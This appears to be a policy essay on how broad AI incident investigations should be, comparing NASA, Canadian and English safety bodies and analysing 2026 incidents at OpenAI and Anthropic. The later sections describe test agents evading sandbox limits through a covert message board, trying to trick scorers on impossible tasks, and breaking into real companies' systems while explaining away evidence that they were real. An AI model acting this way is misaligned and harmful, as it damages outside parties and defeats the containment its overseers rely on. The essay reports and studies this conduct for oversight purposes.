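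The Rogers commission had investigated management too, so this history does not show that a narrow investigation failed and a broad one succeeded. Of the commission's remedies, the technical one lasted. The redesigned joint caused no accidents in the 110 flights after Challenger. NASA also set up the new safety office, but the Columbia board found that it lacked the authority and independence the commission had intended. Supporters of organizational investigations can argue that NASA never properly carried out the recommendations. A sceptic can reply that organizational recommendations are prone to this failure, because it is much harder to check whether managers listen to engineers than to check a new joint.

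The Columbia board tried to make its organizational remedies more concrete. It called for a separately funded technical authority, independent of the shuttle program, to decide on all exceptions to technical requirements. It had also studied the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear reactor programs, which kept such decisions away from people with a schedule to meet.

A large piece of foam came off again on the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, but missed the shuttle. NASA stopped flying for almost a year, which looks like a change of attitude in an agency that had treated falling foam as routine. It lost no more crews before retiring the shuttles in 2011, but it flew only 22 missions after Columbia. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 safely without changing anything.

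### Why the developer may be a better unit than the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a related argument about AI regulation rather than investigations. They want laws on the most advanced AI to apply to companies instead of particular models or uses. For example, a law might cover every developer that spends more than a billion dollars a year on advanced AI research.

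Part of their argument is that models are difficult to define in law. Developers often make a new model by adjusting or combining old ones, so any rule about "new models" has to say how large a change counts. Measures of size also go out of date. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released that same month and that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Companies are easier to identify and change more slowly. Investigators could also benefit from focusing on companies, because they have the same trouble deciding where one system ends and the next begins.

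Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. A reviewer who assessed each model separately could miss the risk of using them together.

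They also expect a failure in one part of a developer to spread to others. If a company uses a misaligned model to build new models or monitor its security, the damage could go well beyond the original product. Because AI developers continue to run and modify their models after release, they are more like banks than drug makers. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

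*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the last two years. An investigator looking at one faulty release would have little reason to compare a company's promises with its behaviour over two years. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is also considering regulation at the company level, through a self-regulatory organization for AI whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

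But even if laws should apply to companies, investigators need not examine whole companies. NHTSA imposes reporting duties on car manufacturers but investigates one defect at a time. An AI regulator could require every large developer to keep records and report incidents, but limit most of its inquiries to the model that failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's position allows this, because they want to put less emphasis on rules about models, not abolish them. Their examples of failures spreading through a company are also hypothetical, so they give investigators reason to check for a shared cause but not to assume one.

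They acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, a law that covers only the biggest spenders, as they propose, would miss those developers, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They are less worried that a large developer would split itself into smaller companies to escape the rules. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that a split would be obvious.

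### Objections to organizational findings

Reason was among the first to question where his ideas had led. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes distant in time and place from the accident. In 2004, Young and colleagues warned more bluntly of a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where somebody had simply made a mistake.

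An investigator who looks for latent conditions will nearly always find some. All large companies, including those without accidents, have deadlines, unfilled posts and managers who overrule objections. Reason himself observed that the deeper an investigation goes, the more it concentrates on latent conditions. The number of organizational failings in a report may therefore depend partly on how long the investigators looked.

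In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) advises investigators to limit the list of causes to those that somebody could have controlled. Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, defends Reason against Leveson, who had dismissed the Swiss cheese model as a row of dominoes under another name. The first domino to fall is enough to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model the next layer normally holds, so each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient. Hopkins calls these failures "but-for" causes, because but for any one of them the accident would not have happened. He proposes the limit because every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, including, for example, an injured worker's decision to come to work that day.

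This is sensible, but it does not verify the remaining causes. NASA could have relaxed its schedule, but nobody can repeat Columbia's flight under less pressure to see whether managers would have obtained the pictures.

Hopkins's account also creates a problem for supporters of broad investigations. If every failed layer was necessary for the accident, then repairing any one of them, including the one closest to the harm, would have prevented it. Supporters therefore have to argue that the same organizational condition will contribute to different accidents later. That is a claim about the rest of the company, and evidence from one accident can't establish it. For NASA, the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew provided some of that evidence.

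Hindsight makes remote causes even harder to judge. Once people know that foam destroyed a shuttle, every earlier decision about foam looks reckless. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has criticised accident analysis on these grounds. Hopkins replies that hindsight biases investigators who are assigning blame but helps those working on prevention, because they can see what the people involved could not. He is right that a safety board can recommend a better procedure without deciding whether anyone was negligent. But hindsight can also make one practice seem more important than it was and lead investigators to recommend the wrong change. Vaughan's approach protects better against this error because she reconstructed what engineers knew before each launch, including the launches that ended safely.

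Another objection is that no evidence could ever refute some organizational findings. In *Revisiting the Swiss cheese model*, a 2006 review he wrote with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, Reason accepted that no crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject his model, though he added that he had never meant it to be a scientific model of that kind. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a picture that helps people from different professions discuss an accident, but they also cite a 2005 study by Perneger that casts doubt on that benefit. Among health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model, only 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes.

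A finding of poor safety culture can have the same fault. Critics can blame the culture whether managers ignore a warning or discuss it at length and then go ahead. Investigators can avoid this by reporting specific practices, as the NTSB did when it found that Uber's supervisors rarely watched the footage of their operators. At an AI developer, they could count how many launches went ahead over testers' objections. Someone else could check that number, and a second count a year later would show whether the company had changed. The psychologists Shappell and Wiegmann similarly complained that Reason's model gave investigators no guidance on what counts as a hole in a real workplace, and they developed the aviation classification system that Ezell and colleagues later cited as a model for AI.

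Organizational findings can also dilute responsibility. Reason noted that blaming front-line staff suits managers because it separates the mistake from the institution, but a vague finding against the institution may suit them just as well. A chief executive will probably find it easier to admit to a cultural problem than to say who approved a release against advice. Supporters of organizational investigations reply that an inquiry can assign duties without assigning guilt. The Columbia board did so when it said which body should decide on exceptions to technical requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, but do not endorse, a rule requiring each developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board of directors.

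Reason later paid more attention to individuals. Aerossurance's *Back to the Future* describes his 2016 book, *Organizational Accidents Revisited*, as an attempt to combine the organizational causes of accidents with the "error wisdom" of people on the spot, who are often the last line of defence. At OpenAI in April 2025, those people were the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. An investigator would need to understand both what they noticed and why it had so little influence.

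## The case for starting narrow and widening when failures recur

One accident is rarely enough to show that a company's practices will cause others. Supporters of a graduated approach therefore want investigators to start with the system that failed and widen the inquiry only when a stated trigger gives them reason to suspect a shared cause. The trigger might be a second failure of the same kind, or a fix that did not work. If the company objected to the wider inquiry, investigators could then point to evidence for it.

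The public bodies that investigate transport accidents in Canada and patient safety in England already combine narrow and broad inquiries, but neither follows a fixed rule about when to widen an inquiry.

### How Canada chooses its investigations

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines, without assigning blame. It received 3,354 reports of accidents and incidents in 2025, far more than it could examine in full (TSB, 2026). Under its *Policy on Occurrence Classification* (2018), the TSB's directors of investigations assign each event to one of six classes. Class 6 is for accidents abroad, and the other five differ in how much work they require.

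| Class | What qualifies | What the TSB produces | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | An event with little chance of teaching anything new | Data for later analysis, with no formal report | 60 days |
| 4 | An event with some important consequences but a low chance of new lessons | A short report without findings or recommendations | 220 days |
| 3 | An event, possibly with several deaths, that is quite likely to yield new lessons | A report with findings and sometimes recommendations | 450 days |
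| 2 | A severe event that affects many people | An exhaustive report, often with recommendations | 600 days |
| 1 | A series of events that form a pattern over time | A broad study called a safety issue investigation | 730 days |

Staff weigh deaths, damage and public concern. From the first event onward, they also look for wider causes by considering whether similar events have happened before, how much other equipment might have the same fault, how many workers follow the same procedure, and whether management or regulatory problems led to the event. A director can move an event to a higher or lower class as evidence comes in, and must record the reasons.

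The emphasis on new lessons could discourage wider investigations, because investigators may learn very little from the tenth accident of a familiar kind. To address this, the policy tells staff to investigate events that resemble unresolved problems, since more evidence could strengthen the case for action.

The TSB investigated the loss of one ferry, the Holiday Island, before widening its focus to vessel fires across Canada. In July 2022, a non-standard repair to the ferry's fuel system failed near Prince Edward Island and started a fire that destroyed the vessel. Investigators found that many staff at the operator and at Transport Canada, the federal transport department, were unsure who was legally responsible for the ferry's safety. On July 23, 2025, the TSB (2025) published its report and opened a class 1 investigation into vessel fires nationwide. In The Safety Mag's *TSB launches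 national probe into vessel fire safety*, the board's chair, Yoan Marier, said, "The same safety deficiencies are coming up again and again."

The board could have widened its inquiry much earlier. According to the TSB's *Marine transportation safety issue investigation M24A0348*, crews and companies had reported nearly 400 fires on commercial vessels in the previous decade, and the board had issued nine safety concerns and 10 recommendations on the subject over 35 years. Its policy requires a pattern for a class 1 investigation but doesn't specify how many events make a pattern. With a stated threshold, the board would probably have started the inquiry sooner.

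An older case is closer to the choice an AI investigator would face. In 2003 a fire broke out in the engine room of the Queen of Surrey, a ferry carrying 318 passengers. The TSB did not examine safety management on the operator's other ferries. But it had also investigated the same company's Bowen Queen and found poor records of repairs to critical equipment. The board said it was concerned that the weaknesses might extend beyond the one vessel. On the graduated view, related shortcomings on two of a company's ferries should lead investigators to look at the rest of the fleet.

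### What a wide inquiry added

For example, the TSB completed a class 1 inquiry into air taxis, the small aircraft that serve remote parts of Canada. Between 2000 and 2017, air taxis accounted for 55 percent of accidents and 62 percent of deaths in Canadian commercial aviation. According to *Air transportation safety issue investigation report A15H0001*, investigators analysed 716 accidents and incidents, then studied the board's existing reports on 167 of them. They also interviewed 119 people from 32 operators.

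The deadliest accidents happened on flights that began in good visibility and continued until the pilot lost sight of the ground. Their pilots averaged 5,000 hours of experience, so inexperience was a poor explanation. The investigators identified two underlying problems across the sector: operators and crews had come to accept unsafe practices, such as flying overweight, and they managed known hazards poorly. An inquiry into a single crash could not have shown that flying overweight was common, even if it had found that the aircraft was overweight.

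The 167 earlier reports made this comparison possible, which supports starting narrow. If the TSB had spent its whole budget on broad studies, it would have had far fewer well-explained accidents to compare. The board could also continue its narrow work after it widened its scope. Baird Maritime's *Canada's Transportation Safety Board releases report into 2023 vessel fire* describes a single-vessel report that the board published during its national inquiry into fires.

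The results have been less impressive. The air-taxi inquiry lasted from May 2015 to November 2019, more than twice the target time, and many of the hazards it described had appeared in studies going back almost three decades. It made four new recommendations when 22 earlier ones that applied to air taxis were still active. In March 2026 the TSB (2026) still listed the recommendation on unsafe practices as active, though it was satisfied with what the government intended to do, and it could not assess progress on closing gaps in the regulations. It rated the response to the recommendation on flight data unsatisfactory and listed the file as dormant. Without data on hours flown, the investigators could not calculate an accident rate for air taxis, and it will remain hard to tell whether the inquiry made flying safer.

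The air-taxi and vessel-fire inquiries also covered whole industries. Canada had about 500 air-taxi operators in 2018, and the TSB was looking for what they had in common rather than for faults in any one of them. These inquiries are therefore good evidence that comparing events can reveal shared causes, but weaker evidence for widening an inquiry to a single company. If several AI developers failed in the same way, an industry-wide inquiry might be the better choice there too.

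### Thematic inquiries in England

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients, mainly in the National Health Service. It replaced the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in October 2023 (Patient Safety Learning, 2024). The law on *The Health Services Safety Investigations Body* requires HSSIB to publish its criteria for choosing investigations. When it declines to investigate an incident, it can tell the people concerned why.

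HSSIB rates each issue as minor, moderate or major on four criteria: the actual or potential harm, how widespread the issue is, its connection to health inequalities, and how likely an investigation is to bring improvement. A problem that occurs across the country scores higher for scale than one at a single hospital. The criteria don't require a second incident, but repetition helps an issue qualify, and AvMA, a patients' charity, notes that a growing pattern may lead HSSIB to investigate.

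HSIB, the earlier body, used fewer resources to widen its work. It noticed that similar problems kept arising in very different fields of medicine, so four reviewers analysed its first 22 national investigations together. They marked the main findings in each report, sorted them with a common framework and looked for themes. One theme was patients' access to care, especially when they moved between services. The reviewers found access problems among teenagers moving to adult mental health services, prisoners transferring between prisons and patients leaving hospital with new medicines. An investigator who studied only prison healthcare would have had little reason to connect these cases.

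An AI developer or its regulator could do the same with a company's past incident reports, at little cost. But the method tends to produce very general themes. Another of HSIB's three themes, "communication and decision making", would fit almost any accident. The reviewers also did not assess whether the 85 recommendations in the 22 reports had worked. HSIB's successor, HSSIB, has since planned a similar review of accountability and oversight across all of both bodies' investigations.

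HSSIB can enter premises, seize evidence and compel people to speak, according to its *How we investigate*. It addresses its safety recommendations to national organizations and asks for a reply within 90 days, but it cannot force anyone to carry them out. An AI investigator with the same powers could widen an inquiry without the company's consent, but would still need someone else to make the company change.

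### Possible triggers for an AI developer

In both countries, the decision to widen an investigation depends largely on the investigators' judgement. Stating the triggers for widening in advance would make it harder for a company to argue, after each failure, that it was too early to look further. Four possible triggers are failures in two products with the same cause, an ignored warning, a failed fix and late detection.

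**The same cause in two products** is the most direct evidence that a company has a shared problem, but investigators will miss it if they stop near the immediate fault. The losses of Challenger and Columbia, for example, match only in how managers treated known damage. Poor records can also hide a match. The TSB's air-taxi team found that an international classification scheme was of limited use because it recorded how accidents ended, not the circumstances that led to them. AI incident records have a similar problem, since some of the classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed sort incidents by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database hosts both kinds but has not applied any scheme to all its entries.

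An ignored warning can justify widening an investigation after a first failure. But relying on warnings would miss companies where staff have stopped raising concerns or never write them down, and those companies may be the most dangerous. It could also penalize a developer for encouraging its testers to object. Someone will have had doubts about almost any launch, so investigators would need to know how often similar warnings had proved unfounded.

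A failed repair could trigger a wider investigation, because a fault that returns may mean the company misunderstood its cause. NHTSA uses recall queries to check for failed repairs. But this trigger would miss a company whose repair works while the practice behind the fault continues elsewhere. NASA's redesigned booster joint never caused another accident, so a rule based on failed repairs would not have prompted a wider inquiry before the Columbia accident. The rule would also miss faults in AI models that a developer replaces before anyone can judge the repair.

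A fix can fail for narrow reasons, too. HSIB describes how British hospitals connected the wrong bags of fluid to patients because an outer bag used to apply pressure hid the label. A patient safety agency identified 84 such incidents. Manufacturers then developed a sleeve meant to keep the label visible, but some versions used a mesh that obscured the second line of text. The manufacturers of those versions needed a better sleeve, and investigating everything else they made would probably have added little.

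Late detection can be a trigger for widening an investigation, because it suggests weak monitoring, which may affect all of a company's products. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. But a company can notice mistakes quickly and still be poor at preventing them. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o misbehaving within two days of completing the rollout, so this trigger would not have led anyone to the gap in its launch tests.

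Each trigger misses different cases, so a developer should widen its inquiry when any one of them occurs, starting with checks that take little effort. It could search its other models' logs for the same behaviour, as Anthropic did in 2026, and reread its earlier incident reports. A full inquiry into the company would follow only if these checks suggested a shared cause. Investigators who decided against a full inquiry could record their reasons, as the TSB's staff do.

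Triggers also create a harder problem, because they give companies a reason to hide recurrences. If a second failure with the same cause could expose the whole company to investigation, its lawyers will prefer to describe the two failures as unrelated. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from failures and to hold companies accountable, because the threat of penalties discourages voluntary reports.

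The same concern arose over a British plan to move HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates health services. Patient safety managers feared that staff would speak less openly to an investigator inside a regulator. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). For AI, triggers would be more reliable if investigators could also use reports from customers and outside researchers, and did not depend on the developer to identify related failures.

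### An illustrative calculation

The value of widening an investigation depends partly on how many failures have shared causes. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection backup equipment provides. The model separates each component's independent failures from the share, called beta, that have a cause affecting all the components, such as a flood that reaches every pump in a power plant. The same division can be used to roughly compare fixing one AI product with changing a company's practices.

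Suppose a company has *n* products that each fail *L* times a year, and a share *b* of those failures comes from shared causes. A single-system fix with effectiveness *f* targets one product's independent failures. If that product stays in service for a share *r* of the year, the fix prevents *r* × *f* × (1 − *b*) × *L* failures. An organizational fix with effectiveness *e* addresses the shared causes in every product, so it prevents *e* × *b* × *n* × *L* failures.

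The numbers here are invented for illustration. The company has six products, each failing 10 times a year. The single-system fix is 90 percent effective, and the organizational fix only 30 percent.

| Share of failures from shared causes | Prevented by the single-system fix, product in service all year | Prevented by the single-system fix, product in service half the year | Prevented by the organizational fix |
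|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 4.05 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| One third | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.25 | 9 |

If the product stays in service all year, the organizational fix prevents more failures when *b* exceeds one third. If the developer replaces the product halfway through the year, that threshold drops to one fifth. In general, the organizational fix prevents more failures when *b* is greater than *rf* / (*rf* + *en*), so the threshold depends heavily on the number of products. For a company with only two products, both in service all year, it would be three fifths.

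The model leaves out cost, and a company-wide inquiry is likely to be far more expensive. It also assumes that both fixes start working immediately. If the organizational fix took effect halfway through the year, it would prevent half as many failures, and the threshold for a product in service all year would rise from one third to one half. Wide inquiries can take much longer than six months, as the air-taxi investigation did.

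More seriously, the calculation omits the possibility that a deep investigation of a single system may find the shared cause. If the company corrects the practice everywhere in response, the investigation can prevent both kinds of failure, and the trade-off in the table disappears. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o came close to this when it identified weaknesses in how the company approved launches. The calculation is therefore more a case against shallow single-system investigations than against single-system investigations in general.

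Nobody knows *b* for any AI developer, and the best argument for the graduated approach may be that narrow investigations are a way to estimate it, though a slow one. If one third of failures have shared causes and each failure is independent of the last, the chance that the first two both have shared causes is only one in nine. After six failures, there is still about a one-in-three chance that fewer than two have had shared causes. An investigator who waits for a clear recurrence could wait a long time at a company where organizational reform would already be worthwhile.

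### When the first failure could be catastrophic

That delay might be tolerable for a chatbot that flatters people, but much less so for a model that could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Critics of the graduated approach can reasonably argue that investigators should examine the company responsible after the first catastrophe rather than wait for a second.

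The Canadian system partly avoids this mistake. A severe event can go straight to class 2, with a large team and an exhaustive investigation, even if nothing like it has happened before. England's earlier body could also investigate new forms of harm without waiting for them to recur. An AI investigator could treat severity alone as a trigger. But a class 2 investigation, though deep, still covers only one event, so after a severe AI incident investigators should also check immediately whether the developer's other models share the suspected cause.

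If near misses count as recurrences, investigators can widen an inquiry before anyone is hurt. A rule that treated each case of O-ring damage as a near miss could have prompted a broad inquiry before the Challenger disaster. But NASA's engineers had come to regard the damage as normal and might not have reported it as a near miss. At an AI developer, someone outside the product team should therefore decide what counts as a near miss.

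Some catastrophes may have no near misses, or none that anyone notices. The graduated approach is poorly suited to these because investigators look beyond one system only after some kind of failure. An investigation of any scope that begins after the disaster is also too late to prevent it. For dangers of that size, developers need routine inspections of their practices before anything goes wrong, as supporters of organizational investigations recommend.

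## Whether one developer's models fail for shared reasons

The most detailed evidence on whether an AI developer's failures have shared causes comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Both companies investigated themselves, published long accounts and agreed to let METR investigate separately.

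The tests were meant to measure hacking ability. In such a test, a model works as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tries to break into a practice target. The developer switches off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the model could do without them. Isolation from the internet is then the main protection for people outside the test.

### The warnings at OpenAI

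OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but they had been getting around restrictions since May. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes these events. Many of them involve Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages so they did not need internet access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | During training runs, agents began leaving each other notes on Artifactory and eventually used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed both around May 26 |
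| June 26–27 | Agents in a hacking test took control of Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic knocked Artifactory out, which led to a second alert | Staff discovered the break-in, took the service offline and blocked the flaws they had found |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
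| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | A third alert concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the test, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day |

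The trouble began with tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to complete. On May 8 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and it made a failed attempt to get out through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent could upload it. Other agents found such notes, and within weeks they had an informal message board.

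OpenAI's July repairs lasted about a day. They closed the routes that staff knew about but did nothing to stop the agents from working together to evade restrictions. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But the staff who handled the June alert had already described Artifactory as an improvised message board, and another team had seen the same thing in May.

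A graduated rule would have justified a wider inquiry before the tests resumed. By July 7, agents had misused the same service in both training and testing, and staff had let a test continue after the first alert. A search for related behaviour would probably have found the May episodes. But investigating the July outage more deeply might have been enough, because OpenAI had preserved the storage of the server it took offline. OpenAI's mistake was to stop at the immediate fault, which made its inquiry too shallow at least as much as too narrow.

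An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release, did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. On July 19 a third model, with different late-stage training, found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of Artifactory.

The agents were reading each other's notes and reusing each other's work, so the three failures were not independent. They can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's models would fail separately for the same reason, but they do show that models with different training can fail together if they share infrastructure. Training may also link the failures. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, so the model may have learned then that such routes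 existed, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

OpenAI's response covered more than the two models in the attack. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but on July 29 it found one more checkpoint still in use. It also stopped training and running models derived from the research model.

The technical report covers the attack, the lessons for security and alignment, and a plan to improve containment, monitoring, training and incident response. OpenAI left its handling of alignment incidents during training and testing to a separate review. It conceded that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals. That review is the part of the inquiry most relevant to whether investigations should look beyond a single system, because it concerns how staff handled warnings in May and June, and those habits could affect any of the company's models.

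### What METR could and could not examine

Hugging Face had investigated first. On July 27, it published a timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. As the victim, Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done inside its systems, but it had no records of how OpenAI had trained them or what warnings OpenAI's staff had received.

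METR could see more in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI defined the relevant period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers, which early accounts had suggested was the motive.

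The agreement excluded the matters that could have shown whether OpenAI had a wider problem. It left out the earlier training incidents, although METR had asked in its July proposal whether training runs reinforced the behaviour under investigation. It also left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the later break-in to its infrastructure. METR could describe what the agents did after the tests resumed but could not assess how OpenAI handled the incident.

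OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

METR's independence is another concern, since it depends on companies to invite it in. The investigators wrote that they knew they might discourage other developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its experiments.

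Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. The first visit was planned for only two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, and on the last visit it supplied a more complete set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps. OpenAI was still investigating, and METR valued being involved that early. The team of three also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". It could hardly have covered months of training runs as well.

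These replies answer the complaint about time better than the one about scope. Spending more days on the same week in July would not have explained what happened in May. METR described the limits of its work openly, and its careful account of the attack is not an outside assessment of OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was also out of scope.

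### How Anthropic's inquiry widened

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents by the following day. It went through 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30.

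In all three incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, stopping after it concluded that the company was real.

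Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a test. On this reading, the models had behaved much as their instructions implied they should, and the remedy was mostly to secure the tests. Anthropic was encouraged that its latest model had stopped on its own, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

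By late August Anthropic had changed its emphasis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In a much longer assessment on September 9, Anthropic called one of these problems "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task.

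Anthropic reached this diagnosis by studying the same incidents in more depth. It used resampling, running a model again from a chosen moment in the record, sometimes after changing the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

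The encouraging result from the internal research model also looked weaker on replay. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had backed off, it backed off again in only about 5.5 percent of attempts. The original result may have been luck, so a count of the July cases would have been poor evidence that newer models behave better.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed a set of test runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The expanded search found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious.

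The prospect of outside scrutiny therefore improved Anthropic's search before METR published anything about the case. This improvement is also a reason to treat a company's first count of incidents as provisional.

On October 9 Anthropic reported on behaviour in other evaluations and in its staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action:

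- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool

Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considered all of them much less serious than the four break-ins and said they had little real-world effect.

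Even so, Anthropic responded with a measure that applied to every model. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, that Anthropic did not yet consider its alignment training adequate for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. If so, the weakness lies in how the company trains its models, and treating each strange form submission as a separate fault would be a mistake.

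METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four break-ins. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and let employees share confidential information. Those terms are broader than its terms at OpenAI. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR has released two other pieces of work on Anthropic, neither of which is a report on the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions from the assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most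 informative. Similar redactions in the incident inquiry would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the failures had a shared cause.

### One partner and four models

The simplest shared cause is the test environment. All four models broke into outsiders' systems during hacking tests built by Irregular, a company that Anthropic had hired, and in all four cases the prompt was wrong about internet access. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as planned would have prevented all four break-ins.

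The problem was partly Anthropic's own, not just that of its supplier, Irregular. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but automated reviewers usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A thorough investigation of the Opus 4.7 incident could have uncovered these practices without examining any other model. Anthropic would still have had to search the other tests to learn who else had been harmed. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

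The incidents may seem more alike than they are because of how they were found. Anthropic was looking for cases like OpenAI's, in which a model reached the internet during a hacking test, so the cases it found all had that in common. The larger search reduces this concern because it covered other kinds of work, but its first stage still looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a failure that had the same underlying cause but happened entirely offline.

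The models' reasoning differed more than their circumstances did. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized. In reruns, it interacted with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the figure to about 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, clear limits in the prompt might have prevented the attack.

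Mythos 5 failed differently, by repeatedly explaining away signs that its surroundings were real. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as a simulation. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. Anthropic is less worried about that incident, though the model then broke into a third party's systems without questioning whether it was authorized to.

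Anthropic groups these cases under biased reasoning and recklessness, and it had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. The categories are useful but broad. Two models can be reckless for different reasons, and a prompt that restrains one may not restrain the other.

### Flawed training environments

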